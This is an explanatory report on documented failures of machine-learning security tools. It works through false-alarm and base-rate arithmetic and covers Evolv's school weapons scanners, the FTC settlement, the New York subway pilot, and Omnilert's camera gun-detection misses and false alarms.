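# Documented failures of AI security tools and what they teach about testing before deployment

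## What counts as a failure of an AI security tool?

An AI security tool is a program that uses machine learning to tell threats from harmless things. Schools and stadiums use such tools to screen visitors for weapons. Security staff use them to watch camera feeds for guns, and companies use them to filter email, detect malware (malicious software) and check code for flaws. Developers build these tools by fitting a statistical model to many examples, rather than by writing rules for what a threat looks like. A model built this way can recognise a threat that nobody has catalogued. But nobody can tell by inspecting the model which threats it will miss, so buyers depend on tests and on records of failures elsewhere.

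No detector is right every time, so a single mistake does not show that a tool is bad. A tool can also perform exactly as its maker promised and still be nearly useless to the guard or analyst who must answer its alarms. Telling these situations apart takes some arithmetic.

### From score to alarm

Most detectors work in two steps. The model turns an input (a file, an email, a video frame, the signal from a person walking through a scanner) into a score. A rule then raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, which sets the tool's sensitivity. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, illustrates this with a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. The filter flags both emails at a threshold of 0.5 but only the first at 0.95, although the model and the scores are the same. Commercial products use their own scales. The antivirus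 program Cylance, for example, scored files from -1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019).

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* separates the statistical problem of estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, from the decision about what to do, such as whether to take an umbrella. scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, sets the threshold at a probability of 0.5 unless the user changes it, and its developers warn that this is wrong for most uses. A doctor looking for tumours would want a much lower threshold, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra test. In the developers' insurance example, the best threshold is about 0.02.

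### Four outcomes and three rates

Checking the tool's decision requires ground truth, which is the independently established answer to whether the item was a threat. Comparing the decision with the ground truth gives four possible outcomes, which engineers lay out in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Real threat | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), or false alarm |
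| No alarm | False negative (FN), or miss | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from these counts:

Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real threats that the tool flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. A "1% false alarm rate" could mean that one harmless item in a hundred sets off the alarm, or that one alarm in a hundred is false. A tool can fit the first description even when far more than one in a hundred of its alarms are false.

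### Why rare threats swamp a good detector

Suppose a company's malware detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it examines a million files a day, of which 100 are malicious. Each day it flags 99 of the malicious files and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The analysts therefore face 10,098 alarms, and the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 1%.

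The cause is the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among everything the tool examines. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

Precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. A perfect detection rate would catch one more file a day and leave precision at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce false alarms to about 100, so roughly half of all alarms would be real. Precision depends as much on where the tool is used as on the tool itself. If half of the million files were malicious, the same detector would produce 495,000 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, a precision of 99%. A vendor who quotes precision from a test set with equal numbers of good and bad files is therefore quoting a figure that few customers would see in practice.

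Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is an even worse guide. The detector in the example is 99% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, because 999,900 of the million files are harmless. For this reason, Google advises developers to avoid accuracy when one class is rare.

Raising the threshold would reduce the 9,999 false alarms, but it could also make the detector miss more real threats. The first row below is the example above, and the other two are invented but plausible settings for the same detector.

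| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Threats missed per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 30 | about 100 | 41% |

Further down the table, analysts have fewer false alarms to review, but the tool misses more real threats. Changing the threshold can't avoid this trade-off, because a stricter cut-off removes real threats with middling scores along with the harmless files that look like them. Only a better model, or better data going into it, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

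*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which are programs that watch computers and networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small office with a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. If a system caught every attempt and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, that share falls to 58%. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, the office would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson expected that people would stop caring when the alarm went off.

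The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy and ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a standard medical example that has the same proportions as the malware example. If a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

His inputs were assumptions, which he called subjective. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he based his claim about human patience on studies of control rooms in power stations and mills, where operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The arithmetic does not depend on either point. When he compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it in the laboratory.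 More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the fallacy persisted and that the field had no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

The same arithmetic makes misses hard to notice. In the malware example, 989,902 files pass without an alarm, and one of them is malicious. If the detector caught nothing, 99.99% of the files it passed would still be harmless, so a customer who judges the tool by how rarely a passed file causes trouble could hardly tell it from an excellent one.

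### Four ways to let a threat through

An ordinary miss is an error expected from the tool's own error rates. A scanner with a 99% detection rate will pass about one weapon in a hundred even when nobody is trying to fool it. Whether that counts as a failure of the product depends on what the vendor promised and what the buyer understood. A single miss is little evidence about the advertised rate, but ten misses in a hundred would be strong evidence that the rate was wrong for that site.

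In evasion, someone deliberately alters an input so that the tool misclassifies it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes flaws in versions of Cylance from before late July 2019 that let an attacker craft malicious files the product would probably classify as harmless. A detection rate measured on a fixed collection of malware doesn't measure resistance to evasion, because no attacker chose those files to defeat the tool.

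Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a tool and the data it processes in use. For example, a scanner tuned on one crowd may be used on another that carries different bags. Axelsson described an early case from an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise, and he suspected this was an artefact of the test, because the testers had varied the attacks between training and test but not the harmless background traffic. When the shift builds up over time, as malware changes, researchers call it concept drift.

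Evasion and drift can overlap. A malware author who rewrites a program until it gets past a filter is evading that filter. If a thousand authors do this over a year, they change what malware looks like, and the filter's owner sees a slow decline with no identifiable attack. The tool's logs may look much the same in both cases. The distinction still matters when choosing a fix, because new training data can correct for a change in malware but may leave open a weakness that an attacker can find again.

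A threat can get through even when the model works. A guard who has already cleared fifty false alarms that morning may wave the visitor on, an alert may go to an inbox that nobody reads, or a manager may have raised the threshold to shorten the queue. Buyers who look only at the outcome will blame the model, but investigators won't find the cause if they examine only the model. In Axelsson's example, a false positive rate that looks respectable on paper leads to human failure because the security officer learns from experience to ignore the alarm.

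### Where the public record comes from

Regulators and inspectors general (watchdogs inside government agencies) produce some of the most detailed accounts of these failures because they can demand documents that outsiders never see. Court filings contain similar material, though each side chooses what helps its case. Vulnerability notes, such as the one on Cylance, are short public notices of a security flaw in a named product.

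Several collections gather cases from many places. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its case studies include an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of over $77 million, according to MITRE's fact sheet. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor 9,218.

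These collections overlap, so a reader who searched all of them would find the Cylance case several times. It has a vulnerability note, a copy of a press article in the AI Incident Database, and an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023), which classes it as an ATLAS case study. MITRE also runs a closed scheme in which trusted contributors share anonymised incident data with each other, SecurityWeek reported.

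### What the record leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps an incident must pass to appear in a public database: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must exist and survive, the record must reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. If half of the remaining incidents passed each step, fewer than 2% would appear in the database. Failures of security tools tend to be lost at several of these steps. If a scanner misses a weapon that then leaves the building in the same bag, nobody learns of the failure, so it is lost at the first step. A company may never trace a break-in to the one email its filter let through. Mengesha and colleagues add that national security can keep terrorism-related incidents out of view.

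False alarms are easier to count than missed weapons, because finding a missed weapon requires searching someone who set off no alarm. OECD's *AI Weapon Scanners in NYC Subway Yield False Positives* reports that a pilot of Evolv scanners in the New York subway produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. If every knife counts as a real threat, precision was about 9%. The entry has no figure for missed weapons, so the detection rate is unknown. Two of the machine-written explanations attached to the entry nonetheless treat the absence of guns as a failure to detect them, although the scanners would also have found none if nobody carried one. The labels are also inconsistent. Of the eight articles grouped under the entry, the monitor's software classed four as incidents, two as hazards (potential harms) and two as background information.

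News coverage adds its own bias. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, which favour the surprising and the controversial, so its contents reflect reporting behaviour more than how often things go wrong. The bias also changes over time, because public interest in AI increases the number of reports while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, treats these effects as partly offsetting and suggests that underreporting probably far outweighs the increase from public interest.

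Vendors and their customers could fill much of the gap, but they have little reason to. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) records that participants in workshops held by the US standards agency NIST complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the result. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. That figure covers AI of every kind, and securities filings exist to warn investors, so a vendor that published a product advisory but didn't tell its shareholders would count as not reporting. The figure is evidence that companies habitually leave AI incidents out of their securities filings, but it is too narrow to serve as an estimate of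 disclosure by security vendors in general.

The law does not yet require much more. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, but the authorities that receive them have no mandate to publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only very severe events and only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. They therefore treat the number of recorded incidents as a lower bound on harm, and warn that a rising count can mean more failures per use, more use, or more reporting.

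## Why did AI weapons scanners in schools miss knives?

The weapons scanner with the fullest public record is Evolv Express, which US schools, stadiums and hospitals use in place of metal detectors. Its maker, Evolv Technologies of Massachusetts, has faced a federal complaint, an investor lawsuit and several news investigations. Public records requests have also revealed some customers' own figures. No court has tested the federal allegations, and Evolv disputes them.

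### What the scanner senses and what Evolv promised

People walk between the two upright sensors of Evolv's Express scanner without stopping. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Software then compares the readings with stored "signatures" of weapons, The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) reports. An ordinary metal detector reacts to both guns and keys, so visitors have to empty their pockets first. Evolv's selling point was software that could tell the two apart.

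Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, repeatedly said that the company's Express scanner had signatures for all guns, all bombs and all large tactical knives. Asked at an investor conference in June 2022 whether Express would have stopped the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, he replied that it would find any weapon that came through: "We won't miss it." Evolv's homepage advertised "Weapons-Free Zones", and the FTC alleged that the company also promised labour costs 70% below those of metal detectors.

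Evolv keeps its engineering private, so any explanation of why its scanners miss knives is partly inference. According to The Intercept, the company told the BBC in 2020 that metal density was one key sign of a weapon. A gun is a dense lump of metal with a fairly standard shape, whereas a knife is a thin strip of steel. The FTC alleged that laptops, binders and water bottles, which also contain metal, had set off the scanner. If the readings from knives overlap with those from school supplies, no setting will both catch most knives and ignore most school bags.

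### The stabbing in Utica

The school board in Utica, New York, bought Express for 13 schools in March 2022 as part of a $3.7 million system, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. On 31 October, a 17-year-old carried a hunting-style knife through the scanner at Proctor High School. No alarm sounded, and he stabbed another student repeatedly in a corridor. The BBC gave the knife's length as more than nine inches and the FTC later gave it as seven, perhaps because one figure is for the whole knife and the other for the blade.

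The Intercept reports that earlier that month, at a parents' night, a law enforcement officer carrying his service revolver walked through the scanner twice without setting it off. When the district asked about this, Evolv told it to set the sensitivity to its highest level. The scanner then flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb.

The accounts differ on when the sensitivity was raised. The Intercept reported that Evolv gave its advice before the stabbing, while the FTC alleged that school officials raised the setting afterwards. If the change had already reached Proctor High, the scanner missed a large knife at its most sensitive setting, and no adjustment would have helped. If it had not, a higher setting might have caught the knife but would also have caused more false alarms. Both accounts could be true if the district raised the setting at other schools first, since a seven-year-old's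 lunch box would normally be scanned at an elementary school.

Superintendent Brian Nolan told the BBC that the district's investigation concluded the system "was not designed to detect knives". The district put ten metal detectors into Proctor High but could not afford to replace the scanners in its other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives on students, one of them seven inches long, but only because somebody had reported each one. The students said they had walked straight through the scanners.

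Nolan's conclusion is stronger than the rest of the evidence supports. The Express scanner can detect knives, but not dependably. It found five in Rockford, Illinois, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

### What higher sensitivity cost

The FTC alleged that after the stabbing, the higher setting in Utica led to a 50% false alarm rate. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*, citing the complaint, reports that the rate had doubled, so it was about 25% before. Figures from two other sites suggest that the rate is the share of harmless visitors who set off an alarm, rather than the share of alarms that were false.

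*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, gives one set of figures, from schools in Dorchester County, Maryland. (An investment affiliate of the article's publisher owned Evolv shares at the time.) Over seven months, the county's scanners raised 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans, or 23%. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, one for every 272 alarms, so more than 99% of the alarms were false. Hell Gate reported the other set, from Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in New York. Over seven months, 194,000 people passed through the hospital's scanners, and just over 50,000 of them, about 26%, set off an alarm. Both alarm rates are about a quarter, which matches Utica's ordinary rate before the change.

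At a 50% alarm rate, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning. That is nearly as much searching as Express was supposed to eliminate.

Much of the FTC's case was that Evolv had told customers they could avoid the trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. In its complaint, which Cera and Koppelman quote, the agency accused Evolv of implying "falsely or without adequate substantiation" that a venue could have both tight security and a seamless entrance. By Ferguson's summary of the allegation, Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and at higher sensitivity its false positive rate rose as high as 50%.

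Evolv's later advice to its customers supports the FTC on this point. In 2023 the company introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives. According to the FTC, Evolv said the setting would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms, and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so staff could pass harmless items around the scanner by hand.

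Granite School District in Utah now has students put their Chromebooks on a conveyor, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The district leases its scanners for $280,000 over four years and pays $250,000 a year for the guards who run them, more than three times the annual cost of the lease. Metal detectors also need guards, so these figures don't show whether Express saves labour.

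In Hemet, California, false alarms slowed the morning lines. The Intercept found that an Evolv manager advised staff there to clear the threat without working out what had set off the alarm, and to send students back through the scanner only when necessary. This keeps the line moving, but it relies more on the judgement of guards who have learned that nearly every alarm is false.

### The stadium test

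Before Utica bought its scanners, a formal test had already shown that the model often missed knives. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The scanner detected most guns but missed two micro-compact handguns (very small pistols) on two passes. It detected knives 58% of the time, according to NBC Chicago's account of the full test report.

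In what appears to be the same test, the BBC reports that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, which corresponds to 10 misses and 14 detections. With so few trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%, even if every pass was independent. The test was too small to give buyers a dependable detection rate, but the misses were enough to contradict the claim "We won't miss it."

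In 2022, Evolv released a 25-page version of the report that omitted the failures. The company described the work as validation by a "fully independent" third party. The full 52-page version became public because IPVM, a trade publication that covers and tests security equipment, received it by mistake after a public records request. The Intercept, which reviewed the underlying documents, reports that Evolv had paid for the research without disclosing it.

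The reason for the cuts is disputed. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped NCS4 design the test, worked with it to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored luncheons at its conferences, all without telling customers. Evolv said it had removed information for security reasons. George argued in a blog post that public marketing should not help "bad actors", and said the company explained the scanner's limits to customers privately.

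George's argument has some merit, because naming the exact pistol that got through would help someone plan an attack. But it doesn't explain the words "fully independent", and Evolv could have given buyers the detection rate for knives in confidence. Customers disagree about whether it did. Nolan complained that Evolv would not tell Utica which knives the scanner could find. The safety director of a school district in Madera, California, told Cera and Koppelman that the company had been open about the limits, and that he had checked by sending police officers through with weapons. He said some small knives could get past on the lighter settings.

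### The 2024 order

The FTC announced its complaint and a settlement on 26 November 2024, after a 5–0 vote, and a federal magistrate judge signed the order on 5 December. Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations under the settlement, whose terms appear in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The agency files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. Because the case settled, no judge weighed the evidence about Utica, the false alarms or the NCS4 report.

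The order bans claims about the scanner's performance only if they are misleading or Evolv lacks competent and reliable evidence for them, although some news coverage described it as an outright ban. These conditions apply to claims about detection accuracy, false alarm rates, screening speed, labour costs and test results. The order defines competent and reliable evidence as objective work by qualified people, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate.

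Evolv also had to let schools that signed contracts between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. This excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or added units more than 45 days after first using the scanner. Evolv said the affected contracts made up about 4% of its recurring revenue. The BBC dates Utica's purchase to March 2022. If Utica signed its contract that month, it was just too early to qualify.

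The exclusions seem to be based on the assumption that schools with experience of the scanner knew what they were buying. A month-long pilot shows a school how many false alarms to expect, but it reveals little about missed knives unless someone deliberately carries knives through the scanner.

The commissioners disagreed only about the remedy. Holyoak backed the complaint but argued that the law did not allow the agency to create a right to cancel (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Ferguson thought creating that right was barely within the agency's authority.

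In a press release quoted by Gizmodo, Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, welcomed the settlement and said that the FTC had not disputed the technology's "fundamental effectiveness", that the company owed no money, and that the inquiry had concerned "past marketing language". He is right about the legal form of the case, because both counts were for deception and the order lets Evolv keep selling the scanner. But the FTC called the advertising deceptive on the ground that the Express scanner failed to detect weapons reliably at ordinary settings. The FTC neither proved nor withdrew that allegation in the settlement.

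### What the New York subway pilot measured

New York's subway pilot ran for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations, which resulted in 118 false alarms and turned up 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or permitted tools such as pocket knives. Their four-sentence statement also omitted how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused a scan.

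These figures measure false alarms fairly well. Officers could check each person who set off the scanner. There were 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.3%, with a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way. Riders at similar stations could expect about the same rate if the police kept the same settings.

The figures say almost nothing about missed guns, because nobody knows how many guns went through. If *b* is the share of riders carrying a gun and *d* is the scanner's detection rate for guns, then the chance of finding none in *n* scans is

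(1 − *bd*)ⁿ

The table gives that chance for 2,749 scans under three guesses about how many riders were armed.

| Riders carrying a gun | Scanner catches every gun | Scanner catches half | Scanner catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 87% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 25% | 100% |

The police had no measure of how many riders carried guns, and anyone with a gun who saw the scanner could have refused the scan or used another entrance. If one rider in 10,000 had a gun, a perfect scanner would still find no guns in about three out of four such trials, so finding none would barely help distinguish a perfect scanner from a useless one. If one in 1,000 had a gun, finding none would count heavily against the scanner.

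The subway pilot's low false alarm rate may be a bad sign, because a low sensitivity setting reduces false alarms but also lets more weapons through. About 5% of subway scans set off an alarm, including alarms for knives, compared with 26% at Jacobi, even though commuters carry plenty of metal. ArcaMax reported that Donald Maye of IPVM took the small number of false alarms as a sign that police had kept the sensitivity low. The two pilots were about two years apart, so changes in the software or in how officers ran the scans could also explain some of the gap.

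### The record since the settlement

Evolv has kept growing. The FTC counted more than 800 schools with Express in 2024. By February 2026 the company was reporting more than 1,500 school buildings and 850,000 people screened a day, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

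The scanner also continues to find guns. KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) reports that it detected a student's firearm at a high school in McKinney, Texas. In response to the charge that it regularly misses weapons, Evolv says it detected 400,000 in 2023, but concedes that "nothing is perfect all the time". It adds that some guns found inside customers' buildings may never have gone through a scanner. This is a reasonable objection to some press reports. For example, after a knife fight at a Columbus high school in 2023, it was unclear how the knives had got in.

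A count of weapons found, however large, can't give a detection rate because it leaves out the weapons that got through. A falling count is also hard to interpret. Cera and Koppelman report that Prince William County, Virginia, recorded 72% fewer weapons other than guns in its first school year with Express. Students may have left their knives at home, but the count would also have fallen if the scanners missed knives and staff, relying on the scanners, looked less carefully.

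Evolv now sells a second machine, eXpedite, which X-rays bags and analyzes the images automatically. Some school districts run it alongside Express, which lets them check cluttered bags with a separate sensor rather than by raising the sensitivity. In June 2026 Evolv announced that eXpedite had joined Express on the US government's list of qualified anti-terrorism technologies. The listing limits a maker's legal liability but is not a published test result.

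Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well commercial AI weapons detectors work, in schools or anywhere else. The best public measurement of how well Express detects knives still appears to be the 24 walk-throughs in Columbus in 2021.

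## What went wrong with cameras meant to spot guns?

Unlike Evolv's scanners, which look for hidden weapons, software that spots guns on camera works from pictures, so it can only find weapons that people have taken out. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells this kind of software to schools, and its two best-documented failures are a missed gun and a false alarm. In January 2025, the software raised no alarm before a student opened fire in a Nashville school cafeteria. Nine months later, near Baltimore, it flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun, and armed police handcuffed four teenagers.

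### From camera feed to police call

Omnilert's Gun Detect software runs on a school's existing security cameras. It searches video frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the next steps. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun, and if the estimate reaches a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the image. If they think it may show a gun, they send it to the school's security staff, along with video and the alert's current status. The school then decides whether to call the police, although the system can also notify chosen police officers directly.

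Without reviewers, the software would send a school district far too many alerts. Baltimore County introduced Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by the following spring. The district counts more than 7,000 connected cameras, while the state's inspector general for education counted 9,500. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over the next two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's initial flags led to a police call. The rate is this low mostly because thousands of cameras run all day in places where almost nobody ever draws a gun.

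The Baltimore County students, who are now suing, cite the inspector general's work as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews objects that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Software that flags a realistic toy gun has recognised the shape correctly, so 99% probably overstates how often the software misidentified an object. But the figure is a fair guide for a principal deciding how to respond to an alert, because almost no alerts required police.

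### Why no alert came at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, in the cafeteria. He wounded other students and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running in the school that day but issued no alert before the gunfire, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), a column by the lawyer Timothy Pastore.

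The school district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, WPLN News reports. Pastore attributes much the same explanation to Omnilert. But the company told WPLN that the district had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, and that this camera pointed at a different part of the room. The company believed the shooter had kept the gun hidden until then.

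These explanations imply different faults. If the shooter was too far away, the gun may have been in the picture but too small for the model to recognise. If the camera faced elsewhere, it didn't capture the gun, so the model's accuracy made no difference. Both accounts may also loosely describe the same situation, because someone on the far side of a large room can be both distant from a camera and outside its view. The camera's recording could show whether the gun was ever in the picture.

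Omnilert also pointed out that the same cafeteria camera, and several others, flagged guns that police officers drew after the shooting. This is good evidence that the software was running and could send alerts, but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because nobody has said how many drawn guns the cameras filmed without raising an alert. Officers searching a building may also hold their guns in plain view for minutes, which gives the software far more frames to analyze than a student who pulls out a handgun and fires.

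A little arithmetic separates the model's accuracy from the coverage of the cameras:

Chance of an alert = *c* × *d*

The chance of an alert is *c* × *d*, where *c* is the chance that the gun comes into clear view of a camera running the software and *d* is the model's detection rate for guns in clear view. If *c* is 25% and *d* is 90%, the chance of an alert is 22.5%. A perfect model would raise it only to 25%, whereas doubling *c* to 50% would raise it to 45%. A vendor can measure *d* in a laboratory, but a school's protection also depends on *c*.

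A school that runs the software on a quarter of its cameras could get *c* above 25% by choosing those at its busiest doors and corridors. But if the shooter keeps the gun in a bag until the attack begins, *c* is close to zero for any advance warning, however many cameras the school connects. By Omnilert's own account of Antioch, software on every camera would have given the school a few moments' notice at most. Pastore writes that Omnilert had marketed the product as able to detect guns "before a shot is fired".

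Using existing cameras makes the product cheaper to install, but it also helps explain the gaps. As Omnilert noted in its statement, most schools consult their cameras only after an emergency. A camera installed for that purpose can record who came and went without covering every table in the cafeteria. Adding gun detection to it leaves the old blind spots in place.

Antonyous Henin, a student shot in the arm in the shooting, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. He alleges that Omnilert's design was defective and that the company failed to warn schools of limits it knew or should have known about, including limits related to camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility. He also alleges that Omnilert's marketing, which promised "unparalleled reliability", was false, and that System Integrations negligently configured and positioned the cameras.

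Pastore thinks the failure-to-warn claim may matter most, because Henin could win on it even if the software worked as designed. Omnilert's defence makes that claim more pressing, because if an alert depends so heavily on which cameras a school connects and where they point, it matters what the company told the district before the district made its choice. Omnilert blames that choice in its statement but doesn't mention what advice the district had.

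After the shooting, Omnilert reportedly removed claims about reliability from its website and added a warning about false alerts. Henin's lawyers call these changes an implicit admission. Pastore doubts that a court will consider them, because judges generally don't accept later improvements as proof of fault, to avoid discouraging companies from making them. No court has yet ruled on any of Henin's allegations.

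The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added Evolv's system in all its middle and high schools. Extra cameras improve coverage, and a scanner at the door at least has a chance of finding a hidden gun. Neither change required a better model for recognising guns on video.

### How a cancelled alert brought armed police to Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County while he and three friends waited for a ride home after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

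| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

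Six police cars were at the school by 7:21, according to the students' complaint, as reported in Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), a republished Maryland Matters article. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports from the same complaint that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon.

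The model made the first mistake. According to the students, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. That number is hard to reconcile with the district's experience, in which fewer than one alert in 100 needed the police. If nine in ten alerts scored at 90% were real guns, no more than about one alert in 90 could have had such a score. Either scores that high were very rare, or the number measured how closely an object resembled a gun, not the chance that a student was holding one. Someone who receives an alert marked 90% could easily confuse the two.

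Omnilert's staff then made the second mistake by verifying the image and forwarding it within seconds. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it had caused the error, and that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it "looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge. The three people who reviewed the alert for the district and the police rejected it within two minutes.

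Omnilert and the district both said the technology had worked as intended. That view is defensible for events up to 7:06. A company reviewer who forwards a doubtful image accepts an extra false alarm to avoid missing a gun, which does little harm as long as someone at the school checks before calling the police. At Kenwood, someone did check and correctly concluded that there was no gun.

Eleven minutes later the principal, Kate Smith, contacted the resource officer. According to the complaint, she sent him a screenshot from the original alert, and he forwarded it to the police department. A screenshot doesn't update when the alert system does. By the time a patrol officer was on the way, the image reviewers had already rejected had become a report of a person with a weapon. The police department already had the correct information, because its own facilitator had taken part in the cancellation.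 Simpson, citing the complaint, reports that the officers who went to the school had not seen it.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints and reported its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner describes them in detail.

The investigators concluded that the software had reacted to Allen's hand, not the bag. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out a little past his fingers, at a slight angle. Omnilert's explanation gave more weight to the bag's colour and the light. If the position of the hand was enough, a phone or a wallet could set off the same alarm, and telling students to leave lookalike weapons at home would not prevent it. To check this, testers would need to change the hand position, the object and the lighting one at a time.

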